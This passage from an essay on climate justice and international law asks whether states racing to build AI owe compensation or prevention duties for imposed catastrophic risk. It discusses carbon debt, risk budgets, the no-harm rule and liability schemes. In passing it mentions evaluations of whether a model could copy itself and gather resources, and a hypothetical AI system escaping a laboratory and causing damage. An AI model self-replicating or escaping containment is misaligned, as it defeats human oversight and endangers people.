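In the café case, the loss and the gain happen together, but in the AI race the gains come first and the catastrophe may never come. If $L$ in the formula means harm that has already happened, it is zero for loss of control, so the beneficiaries owe nothing for that danger yet. But after a catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. The principle can therefore apply to this danger only if the risk itself is the wrong.

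García-Portela describes the principle as a concern for "actual or potential victims", so its defenders already apply it to people climate change has not yet harmed. Unlike future floods, however, loss of control over AI is not practically certain. Suppose Häggström's taxi driver jumps the drawbridge, everyone survives, and he gives his $50,000 bonus to his daughter, who knew nothing about the jump. Does she owe the passengers anything?

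She owes the passengers less than if one of them had broken a leg. But if she thinks the jump was wrong, she should feel uncomfortable about keeping what it earned, and the passengers, who unwillingly bore the risk that earned it, seem to have a better claim to some of the money than she does. One way to price their claim is to ask what they would reasonably have accepted in advance. Roofers and miners accept money for small risks, but few parents would agree to a 1% chance of killing their children for any sum.

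Duus-Otterstrom thinks the case for giving up unjust gains is stronger than the case for giving them to the particular people who were wronged. That could make the duty easier to fulfil for AI, where billions of people are in danger and none has a measurable loss. Beneficiaries could pay to make the systems safer, which would help everyone exposed. They would have to do this while the danger still existed.

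### Proposals to share the gains

Several groups already want AI's benefits to reach more countries. Dennis and colleagues, in a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three things that companies and states could share:

- Resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and training for engineers.
- Access to finished systems, through applications, cheaper services or openly released models.
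- Financial proceeds, through cash transfers, shares in AI companies or a global development fund.

They find three kinds of motive for sharing. One is economic growth, since nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and AI may mainly benefit rich countries. Another is technological self-determination, which would let poorer countries develop and regulate AI themselves instead of depending on foreign suppliers. The last is geopolitical, since sharing could win allies, bring countries into safety agreements and make a state less desperate to win the race.

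Compensation for imposed risk is not among these motives. The closest is a wish that workers who lose their jobs to AI should gain from it overall, which would compensate them for lost work rather than for danger. Dennis and colleagues do discuss risk at length, but as something that sharing might reduce or increase. For example, giving a lagging state better technology could encourage it to race by improving its chance of winning.

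*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution of economic gains with technology transfer and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. It starts from the worry that billions of people will miss out on AI's benefits. That worry is about fair distribution, and it would remain even if AI were perfectly safe.

Whether the money is meant as aid or as compensation for risk affects who receives it. Development aid goes to poor countries, but a rich country with no frontier AI, such as New Zealand, is also exposed to a loss of control over AI and could have a claim to compensation. The amounts would probably differ too. Dennis and colleagues mention a 2024 American initiative that pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries, which is less than two cents for each person living there. That may be a reasonable start for an aid programme, but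 it would be very little compensation for a serious risk to their lives.

Whether sharing is a gift or a debt also affects the conditions a donor may set. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use sharing to pressure weaker ones, or withdraw the benefits once a country depends on them. A state may, within limits, ask for diplomatic support in return for a gift, but not in return for what it already owes, just as Clare may not ask Betty to recommend her café before handing over the money she owes her. A state with such a debt could still reasonably refuse to share a model that criminals might use to attack a third country, but it would then owe the same value in another form.

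## Historical debt

Poor countries have long argued that rich ones owe them a climate debt for using more than their fair share of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions. Part of that debt comes from emissions by people who are now dead and who may not have known that burning coal did harm. The AI race is only a few years old, so a similar claim against the United States and China would avoid most of the objections philosophers have raised to climate debt, but it is much less clear what the debt would be for.

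### How to calculate a climate debt

McLaughlin (2024), in *Global egalitarianism and climate change*, sets out the reasoning behind most claims of climate debt:

1. There is a limit to how much of a resource everyone together may use.
2. Each party has a fair share within that limit.
3. A party that exceeds its share must bear at least some of the costs of the overuse.

The limit on emissions is a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide people can emit while keeping warming below a chosen level. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C, the most ambitious goal of the Paris Agreement, at 150 billion tonnes. That is less than four years of emissions at the current rate.

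The usual rule for fair shares is that each person gets the same amount. If the budget is $B$ and a country has $N$ of the world's $M$ people, its fair share is

$$F = B \times \frac{N}{M}.$$

If the country emits $E$ and its fair share is $F$, its overuse is $E - F$. With a budget of 1,000 tonnes, for example, a country with 5% of the world's people has a fair share of 50 tonnes. If it emits 200 tonnes, its overuse is 150 tonnes, and at $300 a tonne it owes $45,000.

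*Compensation for atmospheric appropriation* (Fanning and Hickel, 2023) estimates this debt for 168 countries. It divides the carbon budget for 1.5°C, counted from 1960, according to each country's average share of the world's population. It compares each share with what the country had emitted by 2019 plus what it would emit by 2050 if every country cut its emissions almost to zero by then. It prices each excess tonne at the cost of avoiding a tonne of emissions, which rises from $198 in 2030 to $547 in 2050. On this calculation, the countries that exceed their shares owe the others $192 trillion by 2050 (range $141 trillion to $298 trillion). The United States owes $80 trillion of this, or about 15% of its 2018 national output every year for three decades.

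That is far more than the $10 trillion of damage that Burke and colleagues attribute to American emissions since 1990. Fanning and Hickel start counting earlier and include future emissions. They also price the cuts that other countries have to make because the overusers left them so little room to emit. A country could owe a lot on this measure even if its emissions had not yet done any damage.

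The answer also depends heavily on the start date:

| Emissions counted from | Total debt | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | $238 trillion | Others owe it 16% of the total |
| 1960 | $192 trillion | Others owe it about 8% of the total |
| 1992 | $109 trillion | It owes 2% of the total |

China has a large population and emitted little until recently, so an early start date gives it credit for many years when it used much less than its share. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom together owe about two-thirds of the total whichever date we choose. Fanning and Hickel prefer 1960 because scientists understood by the 1950s how burning fossil fuels affects the climate.

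Equal shares are also open to doubt. Halme (2007), in *Carbon debt and the (in)significance of history*, points out that emissions are only a means to a decent life, and that people need more of them in some places than in others. She doubts that anyone can work out exactly what a fair share is, but thinks it would be easier to identify shares that are clearly too large. Caney and others object that it makes no sense to divide up emissions in isolation from everything else people need, since someone with a small share of the atmosphere might have a large share of land or schooling. McLaughlin replies that if nobody has a fair share of the atmosphere, nobody can have exceeded one, and we lose a plausible explanation of what the early industrialisers owe and why. American emissions are so high that these disputes probably affect how much the United States owes more than whether it owes anything.

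Countries can't escape the debt by using up the carbon budget. The UN Environment Programme now considers a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). *Using net-zero carbon debt to track climate overshoot responsibility* (Pelz, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) argues that raising the limit would be unfair to the people most at risk, and proposes that countries that overuse the budget remove their excess carbon dioxide from the air. Counting from 1990, it estimates that North America would have an excess of about 201 billion tonnes even if it reached net zero by 2050. Eastern Asia, where most people are Chinese, would have about 101 billion tonnes, and sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia would have none.

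### Emitters who did not know

If a state's people could not reasonably have known that their emissions were harmful, it may seem unfair to charge anyone for those emissions now. Philosophers call this defence excusable ignorance. How much it excuses depends on when the ignorance ended. Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, reports suggested dates from 1840 to 1995. These include 1896, when the scientist Svante Arrhenius published a paper on how carbon dioxide affects temperature, and 1990, when the IPCC issued its first report. Even with the 1990 date, the defence covers only about half of all emissions.

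One reply is that earlier emitters should have known their emissions were dangerous. Another is that people who damage others' property should pay for it even if they couldn't have known. Butt is sympathetic to both replies but develops a third, that the emitters would have acted the same way even if they had known.

Butt's main example is a company that makes a pesticide from either of two substances, X and Y, depending on which is easier to buy. The company learns that X makes people ill but keeps using it. All the evidence suggests that Y is safe, but Y later turns out to be just as harmful. Nobody should punish the company for the illnesses Y caused, because it didn't know Y was harmful. But it can't honestly say that it would have stopped using Y if it had known, so Butt thinks it should pay Y's victims too. He would treat the company differently from a man who turns on his hall light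 and, through a freak coincidence, badly burns his neighbour, because that man can truthfully say he would have left the switch alone if he had known.

Butt gives two reasons to think that the early industrialisers were like the pesticide company. For much of the period they were conquering and exploiting other peoples, so they would hardly have given up coal for the sake of those peoples' descendants. They also kept emitting after they learned about climate change. Butt accepts that the second reason is weak on its own, because by 1990 whole economies depended on fossil fuels and stopping was much harder than never starting would have been. Together, though, the reasons make it very likely that most of the emissions would have happened anyway.

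Some emitters also knew about climate change before the public did. *Climate Justice and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (Caney 2024) cites evidence that the oil companies Total and ExxonMobil knew about it from the 1970s. In a 1965 speech to its members, the president of the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, quoted a government report on the dangers of carbon dioxide.

AI developers have known about the danger almost from the start of the race. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI considered whether the model might be able to copy itself and gather resources without human help. As Häggström notes, OpenAI concluded that the model probably couldn't do this yet, added that the risks needed further research, and released it. Governments know too. In 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. The researchers who taught computers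 to recognise pictures of cats in 2012 can plead ignorance much more plausibly, even though their work helped make today's models possible.

Ignorance excuses only people who couldn't reasonably have found out about the risk. A president who has heard the warnings can't use this excuse just because he believes the sceptics. Similarly, someone who hears from many experts that a bridge may collapse, and sends a bus across without having the bridge inspected, can't plead ignorance even if he sincerely thinks the experts are wrong.

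Butt's test is most useful for harms from AI that nobody predicts. Suppose a state pushes its developers to release models despite known dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and one of the models then causes a different kind of disaster. The state didn't know about that danger, but it went ahead despite others that were just as serious, so like the pesticide company, it should probably pay.

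### Emitters who are dead

The philosopher Axel Gosseries argues that people alive today don't inherit the debts of dead emitters, such as those who burned coal in 1880, because we aren't responsible for what others did before we were born, or even before we grew up. If he is right, the age of the debt matters even when the emitters knew their emissions were harmful.

Caney points out that companies are agents too, and many last much longer than people. An oil company that knew about climate change in 1975 can pay for what it did then, even if all its directors from that year are dead. States last even longer. Shue and others think a state's present citizens can therefore owe compensation for what the state did before they were born.

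Posner (2016), a law professor, objects that this passes guilt on to Americans whose families arrived long after most of the emissions. In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), Posner and his colleague David Weisbach reject the idea that a nation can be collectively guilty. Farber (2012) replies in *Climate Justice*, a review of their book, that they confuse punishment with compensation. After the first Gulf War, for example, the United Nations made Iraq pay for the environmental damage it had caused, although many Iraqis had no part in the war. Similarly, a new American citizen helps repay money that the government borrowed before she arrived, and nobody thinks she is guilty of borrowing it.

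Caney is more doubtful about charging citizens. He suggests that they are liable for their state's decisions only if they all had a real and equal chance to influence them, companies did not determine the policy, nobody misled or manipulated the citizens, and the policy served everyone's interests impartially. Few states have met these conditions in their energy policy.

Nearly all the presidents, ministers and company heads who set the pace of the AI race are still alive, as are the companies' shareholders, so death is not yet an obstacle to charging them. But Caney's conditions still make it hard to charge taxpayers, who have had little influence over the race in either country. If these conditions are right, the companies and the officials who encouraged them owe most of the debt. A schoolteacher in Ohio or Sichuan would not owe it, though she might still have to pay something because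 she had benefited or because her country could afford it.

The advantage is also temporary. If other countries wait until 2080 to ask for payment, the people who ran the AI race will be dead, and their grandchildren could make the same objection Americans now make about coal.

### People who would not have existed

If the Industrial Revolution had never happened, people would have met different partners and had children at different times. After two centuries of this, almost nobody alive today would have been born. A farmer in Bangladesh whose fields flood can't say that industrialisation made her worse off, because without it she would never have existed. As long as her life is worth living, the early emitters seem not to have harmed her. Parfit called this puzzle the non-identity problem.

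This reasoning would excuse too much. Suppose a company buries mercury under a field in 1950, and in 2020 the mercury poisons a child playing there. The child's grandparents met while working at the company's factory, so she owes her existence to it. The company has still injured her, and almost everyone would say it should pay for her treatment.

Philosophers disagree about how to explain this. Lukas Meyer, whose work on emissions Butt cites, uses a threshold notion of harm. On such a view, someone harms the child by leaving her below a decent standard of health, whatever would have happened otherwise. The fair-share argument avoids the problem because it doesn't compare the farmer's life with a different history. She is alive now and has as good a claim to use the atmosphere as anyone else, but other people have used most of it up. The problem also doesn't arise for emissions since her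 birth, which are around half of the total if she is in her late thirties.

The objection is weak against a claim about AI. Most people whom AI could kill in the next ten years were born before the race began, so they don't owe their existence to it. The race will affect which children are born from now on, if only because it changes where people work and whom they meet. Those children could still complain of the danger, for the same reasons as the child in the field.

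### Posner and Weisbach's other objections

According to Farber, Posner and Weisbach want a climate treaty and far more help for poor countries than anyone is seriously proposing, but they don't want rich countries to pay as compensation for the past. Posner and Sunstein took a similar position in 2008. They accepted that people who wrongfully harm foreigners owe them a remedy, but found "serious problems" in applying this to the climate. Sunstein (2025) now argues in *Climate Justice* that anyone who is injuring others should stop and pay for the damage, and that this applies to wealthy nations' emissions.

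Posner argues that industrialisation also gave the world steam engines, computers and vaccines. He thinks that unless climate change becomes catastrophic, these benefits will exceed the damage and rich countries will owe poor ones nothing. But vaccines and penicillin don't make up for the emissions of sports cars. The exception for catastrophe matters even more for AI, because catastrophe is what people fear most from the race.

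Posner and Weisbach also question how unequal emissions are, because farming and deforestation in poor countries add to the total. Farber replies that, even with these sources included, the twenty richest countries produced 40% of greenhouse gas emissions in 2000 with about one-eighth of the world's people. AI development is more concentrated than emissions, so this objection doesn't apply to AI.

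Their practical worry applies best to AI. They fear that demands for compensation could wreck a climate treaty, which would hurt poor countries most. An agreement to slow the AI race needs both the United States and China, and neither is likely to negotiate if it must first admit a large debt. Farber replies that this doesn't show the claims are wrong, and that rich countries can also wreck a treaty by ignoring poor countries' claims. He is right about climate, because a treaty without India would fail. But the United States and China could do a lot to slow the AI race without India's help, so they have less reason to listen. Poorer countries might sensibly ask for safety measures first and argue about the past later.

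### A danger that leaves nothing behind

A claim of historical debt survives the usual objections better when it concerns AI risk than when it concerns emissions, but it faces a difficulty that climate debt doesn't, because a risk that causes no harm leaves no damage to repair. Carbon dioxide from a coal fire in 1926 is still warming the planet. If AI developers take a 1% risk of catastrophe in 2026 and nothing goes wrong, that risk is over by 2027, and other countries have as much room to take risks as they had before.

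The part of a climate debt that comes from overuse therefore seems to have no equivalent in the AI race. As Halme explains, people are entitled to a share of the atmosphere only because it can absorb a limited amount before people get hurt, and each tonne uses up some of that capacity. Any compensation for the years of danger from AI would be for a wrong, like a fine for speeding, rather than for overuse.

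A racer that puts others at risk but harms nobody still keeps its profits and its lead. If what it owes depends on the advantage it took, as Shue thinks, it could owe a great deal.

Some of the danger from AI also accumulates, much like carbon dioxide in the air. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't recall every copy, and someone may find a way to misuse the model years later. Discoveries about how to build more powerful systems last too, and they make it easier for less careful developers to build such systems. This lasting danger grows most when developers publish their models and methods, which is also the cheapest way to share the benefits of AI with poor countries.

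### A budget for risk

Anyone who sets a carbon budget has to decide how much risk to accept, because nobody knows exactly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) estimates that people can emit another 130 billion tonnes and have a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. For an 83% chance, they can emit only 30 billion. Governments could try to set a similar risk budget for AI by agreeing on the highest total chance of catastrophe they would tolerate and then dividing it up.

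They would need a total for the reason Häggström gave, that risks add up from one release to the next. If each new model has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in $n$ releases is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

At 2% per release, the total grows quickly:

| Number of releases | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
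| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |

To keep the total for 35 releases down to 2%, each one could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

The risks probably aren't independent. If all the models are built in much the same way, they might all share a fatal flaw or all lack it. In the extreme case, every release would have the same outcome as the first, so the total risk would be 2% for any number of releases. But later models will be more capable, so each may be more dangerous than the last. The total could therefore be well above or well below 51%.

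A deeper problem with a risk budget is that after 34 safe releases at 2% risk each, the chance that the next one causes a catastrophe is still 2%. A developer could therefore argue that the earlier risks no longer count and that it should get a new budget. If developers could reset their budgets after safe releases, the budgets would limit nothing. This argument fails for carbon because past emissions keep warming the planet, whether or not anyone records them.

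A budget can still bind people who have agreed to it. Suppose a town lets each of two chemical companies run one dangerous test. The first company runs its test, nobody is hurt, and it asks to run another because the first had no lasting effect. The town can fairly refuse, because it agreed to only two tests. No such agreement exists for AI, so no state has exceeded an agreed share. The racing states have still probably taken more risk than the rest of the world would have allowed them, but nobody can say how much more, because nobody can measure how risky each release was.

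It is also unclear who could claim a share. If the world accepted a 2% risk and divided it equally per person, China could impose about 0.34 percentage points and the United States about 0.08. Most countries have no frontier developers, so they couldn't use their shares, though they might sell them, as countries sell permits to emit carbon dioxide.

A right to take a share of the risk would be a strange thing for a country to own, since people all over the world can use the same AI model. If ten countries each used their share to build their own model, everyone would face ten dangers for benefits that one careful project might have provided. Countries would therefore do better to claim a share of the benefits, and a say in how much risk anyone may take, than a share of the risk.

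### States that start late

Limits on emissions can preserve an early lead. If every country had to cut its emissions by the same percentage, Americans would keep the right to emit several times as much per person as Indians, simply because Americans had emitted more in the past. Fanning and Hickel find that 55 countries, including India, would have to give up more than three-quarters of their fair shares to keep warming to 1.5°C. Those countries have a strong claim to compensation, because they would be giving up what others had already used.

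A country such as India or Brazil might make a similar complaint about AI. It could say that the United States and China raced while there were no rules and want to stop everyone else now that they are ahead.

Whether this is fair depends on the kind of limit. A ban on all new training of large models would freeze the lead, since the leaders would keep their best models and nobody else could train equally good ones. A ceiling on how capable models may be would let India catch up, since the leaders would have to stop at the ceiling while India could continue until it reached the same level. But the leaders would still keep the wealth and military advantages they had already gained from AI, just as a limit on emissions lets rich countries keep their railways and universities.

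The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five states as nuclear powers and required its other members never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons, and many other members consider the disarmament promise broken. States behind in AI would have good reason to refuse a similar bargain unless its limits applied to the leading states from the first day.

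However, late starters can't fairly demand a turn at endangering everyone. If the United States had no right to risk the lives of Kenyans, the fact that it did so doesn't give India the right to do the same. A poor country's claim to burn coal is different because it rests on people's need for energy, and would exist even if nobody had burned coal before.

Late starters also can't reasonably ask for looser safety rules while they catch up. Posner and Weisbach think it is plausible to give developing countries more time before they have to restrict emissions. This works for carbon dioxide because a few extra years of emissions from a small economy add only a little to warming. But a single careless AI developer in any country could cause a catastrophe. Late starters have a much better claim to use models that others have already built and tested, and to vote on whether anyone may go beyond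 the ceiling.

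## What states owe: prevention, compensation and offsetting

Emitters can cause less harm, compensate the people they harm, or offset their emissions by removing carbon dioxide from the air. A state in the AI race could try something similar, but a catastrophe might leave nobody to compensate, and the risk from AI is harder to remove than carbon dioxide. Prevention therefore matters even more for AI than for emissions, and international law already has a rule about preventing harm.

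### The no-harm rule

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in western Canada, damaged crops and forests in the American state of Washington. The two countries went to arbitration, and in 1941 the arbitrators ruled that no state may use its territory, or let anyone else use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. They made Canada responsible for controlling the smelter, although a private company owned it. This was the first ruling to recognise the no-harm rule, but the rule applied only if the harm was serious and proved by "clear and convincing evidence". Nobody could meet that standard for loss of control of AI, because it has not yet injured anyone.

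Sixty years later, the International Law Commission (2001), a group of legal experts who work for the United Nations, adopted a version of the rule for dangers that have not yet done any harm. Its articles on hazardous activities put prevention first because compensation often can't restore what people had before an accident. They require a state to act if there is a high probability of significant harm abroad, or "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Loss of control fits the second description well, even if the chance of it is only 1%.

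The articles require due diligence, which means that states must take proper care but needn't guarantee that no harm occurs. The International Law Commission expects more care the greater the possible harm, and more from rich, well-organised states than from poor ones. A state must license dangerous activities in advance, keep up with new science and consult the states at risk, though those states get no veto. It can't plead that it underestimated the danger, because the test is what a properly informed observer would have known. A licence isn't permanent, because a safe activity can become dangerous. The Commission gives the example of a reservoir after an earthquake. A government that had no reason to supervise AI research in 2012 may have a duty to supervise it now.

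The articles are harder to apply to AI because they cover only harm that comes from an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to leave out harm from states' monetary, social and economic policies, so a country whose call centres lose business to American software would have no claim. It also says that the articles cover the danger that stockpiled weapons will explode by accident, but not the danger that someone will use them in a war. By this reasoning, criminals' misuse of AI seems to fall outside the articles. Loss of control looks more like the accidental explosion, but a lawyer could argue either way, since explosives are dangerous because of their physical properties, whereas an AI system would be dangerous because of how it makes decisions.

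The articles also don't settle who pays if prevention fails. Pemmaraju (2023), who served as the Commission's special rapporteur, recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that an early plan would have made states pay even if they had taken proper care. Opponents objected that the activities were lawful. After the Bhopal disaster, at a plant controlled by an American company, developing countries also worried about having to answer for dangers they had no means of assessing. In 1992 the Commission decided to finish the rules on prevention first. A country that hosts an American company's data centre could fairly raise the same worry, since it may not know what the company is training there and the American government is much better placed to find out.

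As of 2015, states had not turned the articles into a treaty; the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) listed none. But courts treat the duty behind them as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

### The court's climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. It was only the court's fifth unanimous advisory opinion in nearly 80 years, according to the American Society of International Law.

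The International Court of Justice held that the no-harm rule requires states to use all the means reasonably available to them to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that the standard of care is "stringent". It rejected some states' argument that the rule covers only direct damage, such as fumes that cross a border, and not a global process to which everyone contributes. A state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies. The duty also applies before any harm has happened, and when several states create a danger together and their shares are hard to work out.

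In the Court's view, a state can act unlawfully without causing any damage. Causation matters only when another state asks for reparation, and that state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the unlawful act and its own loss. The Court refused to presume such a link, but it rejected the claim that nobody could ever prove one. An emitter can't escape responsibility just because others contributed to the same damage, and an injured state can claim against one emitter without claiming against them all.

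Similarly, a driver who speeds past a child and misses her has acted wrongly but has no injury to pay for. The opinion would also offer little defence to a racing state that blamed its private companies or pointed out that its rival was racing too.

However, the Court was interpreting environmental law, and a rogue AI system isn't pollution. An earlier case that the Court relied on may be a better precedent for AI. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Albania had not warned the ships. The Court held in 1949 that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. That principle isn't limited to the environment, and the American and Chinese governments can hardly claim to be unaware of the dangers of AI.

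A bigger difference between climate change and AI is the strength of the evidence. One reason the Court set such a high standard for emissions was that scientists have "indisputably established" the risk, and it could rely on the IPCC's reports. Experts still disagree about the risk from AI. The Court also said that a state must take more care when the possible harm is more serious or more likely, so a judge might still demand a lot of care over a small chance of extinction. But nobody can be confident of that until a court considers a case about AI.

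In May 2026 the UN General Assembly welcomed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran were among those voting against, and that the American delegate spoke of "so-called obligations". The UN Secretary-General is to report in 2027 on how to improve compliance. The resolution still says that a state in breach may owe "full reparation to injured states", according to the Bangladeshi news agency BSS, but negotiators dropped a plan for an international register of climate damage.

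Neither the opinion nor the resolution is binding. If the United States rejects the rule for emissions, where the evidence is strong, it will probably reject it for AI too. The rule could still help other countries by giving them a reason to ask for risk assessments and consultation that most governments have accepted in another field.

### Is there already a duty to regulate AI?

The law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely mainly on the precautionary principle and the right to life.

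Under the best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. Druzin and his colleagues argue that this is now a general principle of international law, because treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and trade rules on food safety use it too. But they also cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, which found that no international court had yet recognised it as a principle of general or customary law, and at least one scholar who thinks it applies only to the environment.

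The professors also need the precautionary principle to require action, not just permit it. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must act on "plausible indications of potential risks". Under a weaker reading, the United States could restrict dangerous AI products without breaking trade law, but it wouldn't have to. Under a stronger reading, developers would have to prove their products safe, as Häggström also wants. The International Court of Justice declined to read precaution that way in a 2010 case about pulp mills on the Uruguay River.

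Even a binding precautionary principle might not tell a state what to do if it fears catastrophe whether or not it races. An American official could say that precaution requires racing, because Chinese domination would be irreversible too. Sunstein similarly argues that strong versions of the principle can forbid both action and inaction. As *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* points out, he still accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That is a good answer to people who want to race for economic growth, but it doesn't help the official choose between two catastrophes. She would still need evidence that the rival is dangerous and that racing would make the world safer.

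The second half of the argument uses the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN committee that monitors the treaty says states must take proper care against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. Governments must license and supervise such activities, including private ones. Druzin and his colleagues conclude that governments must do the same for AI, and that the duty also protects people abroad.

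The complaint by some Torres Strait islanders that Australia had failed to protect them from rising seas is a closer parallel to AI than the waste site or the reservoir. Engineers understood those two hazards, and the victims lived next to them. In the islanders' case, the UN committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government that is slow to regulate AI could also argue that it still has time.

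The Covenant is also hard to apply to the two states that matter most. China has signed but not ratified it, and the United States holds that it protects people only on American territory. The professors can reply that the right to life is also customary law. But they chose human rights law partly because it has tribunals that can hear complaints, and a Kenyan has no tribunal that can hear a complaint about American or Chinese AI.

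The legal duty is therefore uncertain, but a state that endangers foreigners would have a moral duty to take most of the same measures. Even if the law did not require cheap precautions, it would be hard to excuse a state for skipping them.

### A fund that admits no debt

When prevention fails, the usual remedy is compensation. UN Geneva's *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026) reports that, after the General Assembly's vote in May 2026, the UN Secretary-General said those least responsible for climate change are suffering the most from it. In 2022 governments agreed to set up a fund for loss and damage, meaning harm from climate change that people haven't been able to avoid.

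The fund is small. The UNFCCC (2025), the UN's climate change body, puts the fund's start-up budget at $250 million for 2025 and 2026 combined. Grants range from $5 million to $20 million, and at least half of the money must go to small island states and the least developed countries. Third World Network (2026) reports that 176 requests were pending by late June 2026. Four of them, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti and totalling $77.4 million, went to the fund's board for a decision. Even at $5 million each, the budget would cover only 50 grants.

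*$250 Million Approved for Initial Phase of Loss and Damage Fund*, by CVF-V20, a group of vulnerable countries, calls the money a welcome first step that doesn't match the scale of the losses. The $250 million is about one forty-thousandth of the damage that Burke and colleagues attribute to American emissions since 1990. According to Third World Network, the fund's board was still trying in 2026 to turn earlier pledges into signed contributions.

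Rich countries have been careful not to call any of this compensation. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they recorded that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for "any liability or compensation". The International Court of Justice accepted that contributions to the fund don't rest on legal responsibility. But it held that the climate treaties leave the ordinary rules on state responsibility in place, so the fund doesn't replace legal claims. A similar fund for AI would let the United States and China pay without admitting wrongdoing, which might make an agreement easier. But a country that doesn't admit it owes anything can easily decide to pay very little.

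The philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo has surveyed the principles that might create a duty to compensate for climate harm. Besides the polluter pays, beneficiary pays and ability to pay principles, he discusses "polluter pays, then receives", which he developed with the economist Justin Leroux. Under this principle, emitters compensate the people they harm. People who gain from warming through no effort of their own, such as farmers in a cold country, then pay the emitters rather than the victims.

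Applied to AI, this principle would stop a developer from using one person's gain to reduce what it owes another. Suppose a free model helps a student in Norway write better essays and helps criminals attack a hospital in Kenya. The developer would owe the hospital the full cost of the attack, and could then try to collect something from the student. Nobody has arranged for developers to compensate victims like the hospital, though developers already know how to charge for the benefits of their models.

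### Claims across borders

A Kenyan patient seeking compensation today would face unclear law. Tran gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model. If the chatbot gives false advice, the local company may well be liable, but the law is unsettled on whether the American company is too. The victim may also be unable to show who was careless, because many companies help to build such a system and nobody fully understands how it reaches its answers. The European Union considered an AI liability directive that would have helped, but never adopted it.

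From compensation schemes in other fields, Tran picks out several ideas that might carry over to AI:

- Strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product does even if it took proper care.
- Channelling, which directs all claims to one party. After a nuclear accident, for example, victims claim from the operator of the reactor and don't have to find out which supplier was at fault.
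- Pooled funds, into which companies or states pay in advance and from which victims can claim.

Together these measures would help the patient a great deal. If the law channelled claims to whoever trained the original model, she would know whom to sue and wouldn't have to prove carelessness. If that company had gone bankrupt, she could turn to the fund. Tran doesn't design a scheme, and doubts that states in an AI arms race will agree on binding rules. But a racing state could do part of this alone by letting foreigners sue its AI companies in its own courts on the same terms as its citizens.

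### When nobody is left to pay

Compensation also gives companies a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose a company has assets worth $W$ and takes a risk $p$ of a catastrophe that would do harm $H$. The expected harm is $pH$. If $H$ is larger than $W$, the company can't expect to lose more than $pW$, so it takes account of at most

$$\frac{pW}{pH} = \frac{W}{H}$$

of the harm. On the made-up figure of $5 million a person, a catastrophe that killed everyone would cost $41,000 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion would then have reason to consider only one part in 41,000 of that. Even this is too optimistic, because after human extinction nobody could sue.

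A government could instead make developers pay when they take the risk. A fair charge would equal the expected harm:

| Added risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone | Charge |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $41 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | $41 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | $410 million |

The $1 trillion company couldn't afford the first charge but could afford the last, so the charge would stop very dangerous projects and let fairly safe ones continue. But nobody can measure these risks anywhere near accurately enough. A regulator could at least reward developers for producing evidence of safety by starting with a high charge and lowering it as they produced that evidence. A state in the AI race would also be tempted to count only its own people. If the United States did, the charge for a one-in-a-million risk would fall from $41 billion to about $1.7 billion.

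The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested another approach, making AI companies pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory and did $10 million of damage before engineers stopped it, the company would normally owe $10 million, but a court could add a penalty for the much worse outcome it had risked. If there are 100 accidents like this for every catastrophe, the right penalty is a hundredth of what a catastrophe would cost. That is $1 billion for a disaster with $100 billion of losses, which a large company can pay, but $410 trillion for human extinction.

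Liability for near misses therefore suits disasters that are large but survivable. It also gives companies a reason to hide accidents, so it would need strict reporting rules and protection for whistleblowers. A catastrophe might also come without any near misses before it.

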